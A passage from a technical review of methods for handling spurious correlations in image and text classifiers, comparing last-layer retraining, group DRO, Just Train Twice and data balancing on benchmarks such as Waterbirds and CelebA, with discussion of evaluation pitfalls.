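Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) found an even clearer case in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*. A larger network pretrained on a bigger version of ImageNet reached 94.0% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group when its features weren't trained on Waterbirds, and 94.3% when they were. The pretraining data included many of the same bird species. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds shouldn't be the main test of whether a training method learns better features.

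Experiments on digits coloured according to their label avoid this problem, because the network can start from random weights. This version has five labels and five colours.

| Share of training digits with the usual colour | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0% | 77.3% |

A network trained without the correlation reached 94.5% accuracy. At correlations up to 95%, retraining the last layer recovers most of the lost accuracy, so the main problem is that layer's weights. At higher correlations the features also get worse, as expected from gradient starvation. But even when worst-group accuracy is zero, the features may still contain information about the digit's shape.

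The features were worst in a test where each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half and a car or truck in its bottom half. When the digit matched the label in every training image, the network misclassified every image in the worst group, and the researchers couldn't recover the vehicle from its features with high accuracy. They could recover it with high accuracy when only 1% of the training images broke this pattern.

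When the bottom half of the image showed a coat or a dress and the digit always matched the label, retraining gave high accuracy. A control that used features from a network trained only on the digits also did well, reaching 92.1% on the clothing task. High accuracy after retraining therefore doesn't necessarily show that the network learned the core feature from the training set, because general-purpose image features may happen to suit the task.

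Retraining only the last layer also has limits on larger problems. ImageNet networks tend to classify by texture when texture and shape conflict. Fitting a new last layer on images with altered textures raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training a whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) reports that, on medical data, the method can help the worst group but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

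### Features that fit individual examples

Last-layer retraining also provides a test of memorization. Kirichenko and colleagues compared three sources of balanced data for the new layer. Here are the resulting worst-group accuracies:

| Data for the new last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation examples | 92.9% | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| Training examples | 90.2% | 80.7% | 58.0% |
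| Training examples, with minority groups left out when training the features | 89.9% | 89.0% | 66.5% |

On CelebA, the network's features were more useful for recognizing new blond men if it had learned those features without training on any blond men. The researchers' explanation is that a network changes its features to fit the rare examples it trains on, so these examples end up with different features from new members of the same group. A last layer fitted to the training examples then works poorly on new ones. Plots of the features on Waterbirds show such a difference, although leaving out the minority groups did not help there.

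Delzer and Bender's retraining on Squares barely helped, but it used training images that the network had already fitted, so the failure doesn't show that the network hadn't learned the core feature. Held-out images would have been a better test.

### Whether robust training improves the features

Group DRO changes the training objective for the whole network, so its higher worst-group accuracy could come from better features, better last-layer weights or both. Izmailov and colleagues separated the two by giving networks trained in different ways the same kind of new last layer. On Waterbirds, the results were:

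| Worst-group accuracy | Original last layer | Retrained last layer |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.8% | 91.1% |
| Group DRO, with early stopping | 90.6% | 90.0% |

The experiments covered six datasets, four with images and two with text. After retraining the last layer, no robust method was more than 1 to 2 points better than ERM on any of them. Retraining also did not improve the best group DRO networks, except on satellite images where the training and test photographs came from different years. Group DRO's advantage on these datasets therefore comes mostly from how the last layer weights the features.

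Regularization also had little effect on the learned features. On CelebA, ERM without a weight penalty had a worst-group accuracy about 5 points lower than ERM with the best penalty, but the highest of all after last-layer retraining. Early stopping made little difference to the features either, even on datasets where worst-group accuracy fell late in training.

Better pretraining and a better network design improved the features. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks on each of two datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA. Networks with higher average accuracy under ERM generally had higher worst-group accuracy after retraining.

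On chest X-rays, however, where the attribute was again the chest drain, retraining often couldn't improve the ERM network. The researchers suggest that the network was already weighting its features correctly. If so, collapsed lungs without a drain may simply be harder to recognize.

### Just Train Twice

Last-layer retraining requires group labels for the examples that it uses. Just Train Twice (JTT), the method of Liu and colleagues, replaces training-set group labels with a network's own mistakes:

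1. Train a network with ERM for a limited number of epochs $T$, and collect the training examples that it misclassifies in an error set $E$.
2. Train a second network from the start, counting each example in $E$ $\lambda$ times and every other example once.

The second network minimizes

$$\lambda\sum_{i\in E}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)+\sum_{i\notin E}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$$

JTT needs a first network that still makes mistakes, because the error set would be empty if that network fitted every training example. On Waterbirds, JTT worked well when the first network trained for 40 to 60 epochs and worse outside that range.

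| Dataset | ERM: worst group | JTT: worst group | Group DRO: worst group | ERM: average | JTT: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% | 97.3% | 93.3% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% | 95.6% | 88.0% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% | 82.4% | 78.6% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% | 92.6% | 91.1% |

Across the four datasets, JTT closed an average of 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO.

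If a network learns the common pattern first, its early mistakes should be the exceptions. That is partly what happened. The error set on Waterbirds contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. But the rates that Liu and colleagues report for each group imply that most of the set was something else:

| Group | Share of the training set | Approximate share of the error set |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 19% |
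| Landbirds on water | 3.8% | 27% |
| Waterbirds on water | 22.0% | 53% |
| Landbirds on land | 73.0% | 1% |

More than half of the mistakes were waterbirds on water, even though the background there points to the right label. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because waterbirds are the rarer class. On CelebA, by the same calculation, blond women make up about three quarters of the error set and blond men 9%. The early mistakes therefore reflect the rarity of the class as well as the misleading attribute, and some of JTT's benefit probably comes from balancing the classes.

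Two changes to the Waterbirds error set support this reading. Removing the waterbirds on water lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every example in the set with a random one from the same group lowered it only to 86%. The improvement therefore comes from giving certain groups extra weight, and hardly depends on which particular images the first network got wrong.

On MultiNLI, the worst group made up 1.0% of the training data and only 2.2% of the error set, and JTT gained less than 5 points there. Early mistakes identify a group poorly when the attribute isn't their main cause.

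It also helps to keep the error set fixed. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.6% when the set was updated every 50 epochs using the second network's mistakes, but 77.1% when it was updated every 10 epochs. A related method that repeatedly selects the examples with the highest current loss reached 75.9%. The share of waterbirds on land among its selected examples fluctuated between 1% and 10% during training.

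### Balancing the data against well-tuned ERM

Idrissi and colleagues tested how much such methods improve on simpler ones. They tried 50 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and weight penalty, for each of seven methods and ran each combination five times. They chose the settings and stopping time with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. "Reweighting" here means drawing examples so that the classes or groups appear equally often. The last column gives the average when they instead chose the settings by average validation accuracy, which requires no group labels.

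| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean | Mean without validation group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 | 57.9 |
| JTT | no | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 | 54.4 |
| Reweighting classes | no | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 | 63.1 |
| Subsampling classes | no | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 | 45.2 |
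| Reweighting groups | yes | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 | 61.2 |
| Subsampling groups | yes | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 | 68.4 |
| Group DRO | yes | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 | 65.6 |

ERM reached 79.7% on CelebA, compared with 47.2% in Liu and colleagues' experiments, which used the same objective and type of network. Most of the apparent gain from a new method can therefore disappear when ERM is tuned as thoroughly. JTT's mean was only 0.6 points higher than ERM's.

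Reweighting the classes, which doesn't require an error set, did slightly better than JTT. This is consistent with the large share of rare-class examples among JTT's early mistakes. Subsampling the classes did poorly, perhaps because it discards some of the few examples in the rare groups.

Group DRO had a clear advantage only on MultiNLI. Few of its sentences contain a negation word, so the network has to learn other features anyway. Subsampling the groups would leave only 9,126 of 206,175 examples, which is a lot of data to discard to remove a pattern that affects so few of them. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that group DRO can discourage the network from using the pattern more flexibly than subsampling can.

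They also tested the methods without early stopping or a strong weight penalty. Mean worst-group accuracy fell by 1.5 points with group subsampling and by 6.5 to 12 points with the other methods, as expected from the max-margin argument.

In a much larger comparison, *Change is Hard*, Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. The algorithms improved on ERM for some types of difference between groups but not for others. The paper also reports a trade-off between worst-group accuracy and other important measures, so the ranking of methods depends on the measure.

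### Why discarding data can help

Sagawa and colleagues used memorization to explain why discarding majority examples helps. Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, add a geometric reason. A max-margin boundary lies midway between the closest points of the two classes. These points are extreme values, and they are usually more extreme in a larger sample.

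Suppose a classifier uses a single number, which is normally distributed around −4 for landbirds and 4 for waterbirds, with a standard deviation of 1. Among 10,000 landbirds, the one closest to the waterbirds is on average 3.85 above the landbird mean, at about −0.15. Among 100 waterbirds, the one closest to the landbirds is on average 2.51 below the waterbird mean, at about 1.49. The boundary halfway between these points is at 0.67 instead of 0. This makes a new waterbird about 14 times as likely to fall on the wrong side, although the risk is still only 0.04%. Keeping just 100 landbirds moves the boundary back to about 0.

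This effect depends on the distribution's tails. If the values were spread evenly within a distance of 1 from each centre, the most extreme landbird would be 1.00 from its centre and the most extreme waterbird 0.98. The boundary would move by only 0.01, so discarding data would make almost no difference. (The paper's summary speaks of "heavy tails", but its main example is the normal distribution, whose tails statisticians call light. What matters here is that larger samples keep producing more extreme values.)

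When the groups inside each class are unequal in size, the boundary tilts towards the attribute. The majority's extreme examples can reach so much further than the minority's that no minority example is among the points closest to the boundary, and the classifier is then the same as if the minority were absent. Nagarajan and colleagues' geometric skew works in a similar way, and the result about tails helps explain when that skew occurs.

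The paper guarantees only a modest tilt toward the attribute. In its example with normal distributions, the minority's size can grow as the square root of the majority's, as with 100 examples against 10,000. Its conditions then limit the attribute's weight to about 12% of the core feature's. A weight that small can cause errors on borderline examples, but it can't explain why a classifier would mostly follow the attribute.

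Chaudhuri and colleagues also tested real features. They reduced the 2,048 features of an ERM network to the four combinations that capture about 99% of their variation, then fitted a linear classifier to those four.

| Worst-group accuracy with four inputs | All data | Balanced by subsampling |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 66% | 89% |
| CelebA | 40% | 83% |

A linear classifier with four inputs can't memorize thousands of examples, so discarding data can help even without memorization in the last layer. The main combination of features on Waterbirds also had long tails. Together, these results are moderate evidence that tails contribute. But the researchers didn't vary the tails while keeping everything else the same. A classifier with so few inputs may also be unable to separate the training data, in which case the groups' shares of the average loss matter too.

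### What the measurements depend on

Most of these comparisons use group labels to choose settings, even for methods that train without them. In the experiments of Idrissi and colleagues, the best method with group labels in training averaged 4.3 points higher than the best method without them. Removing the labels from the validation data lowered every method's average by 10.4 to 24.4 points. Liu and colleagues found a similar drop for JTT, whose worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA when they tuned it for average accuracy. Both results are below those of ERM tuned for worst-group accuracy.

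The validation set can be small. JTT still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with 119 labelled validation images, but only 76.0% with half as many. At that size, the smallest groups have about six images each, so one mistake changes their measured accuracy by about 16 percentage points.

If group labels aren't available, developers can choose the model with the highest accuracy on its worst class. Yang and colleagues found this surprisingly effective. One reason may be that the rare group is a larger part of its class than of the whole dataset. Misclassifying every blond man would lower average accuracy on the CelebA training set by 0.85 percentage points, but it would lower accuracy on the blond class by 5.7 points. The method can't help much if a group is a small part of a large class.

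The final comparison is also noisy because the groups are small. The CelebA test set has 180 blond men, so each photograph accounts for 0.56 points of accuracy, and the difference between last-layer retraining (88.3%) and group DRO (88.9%) is about one photograph.

Taking the minimum over several groups biases measured worst-group accuracy downward, and the bias grows with the number of groups. Suppose a model is 90% accurate on every group and each group has 100 test examples. The lowest measured accuracy will average about 87% with four groups and 85% with sixteen. On CivilComments, Kirichenko and colleagues used 16 overlapping groups, while Izmailov and colleagues used four, based on whether a comment mentions any of the listed identities. Worst-group accuracies from the two studies therefore aren't directly comparable, and the four broad groups could hide a failure on comments about one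 religion.

A training program can't distinguish a photograph of a waterbird on water wrongly labelled "landbird" from a real exception to the usual pattern. If 2% of the Waterbirds training labels were wrong, there would be 96 mislabelled images and only 56 waterbirds on land, and JTT would give many of the mislabelled images extra weight. Wrong labels may also be why training on the hardest examples hurt the worst group on CelebA in Dharmasiri and colleagues' experiments.

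The 2026 methods that look for groups without labels have related limits. UNMASK's patterns missed two of the eight CivilComments identities. Delzer and Bender's heatmap clusters on CelebA followed background colour instead of gender, so a method that balanced them would have corrected for the wrong attribute.

Finding a real group doesn't guarantee a benefit either. Garg and colleagues' network identified the skin-lesion images that contained coloured patches, but group DRO had barely improved on ERM for images without patches.
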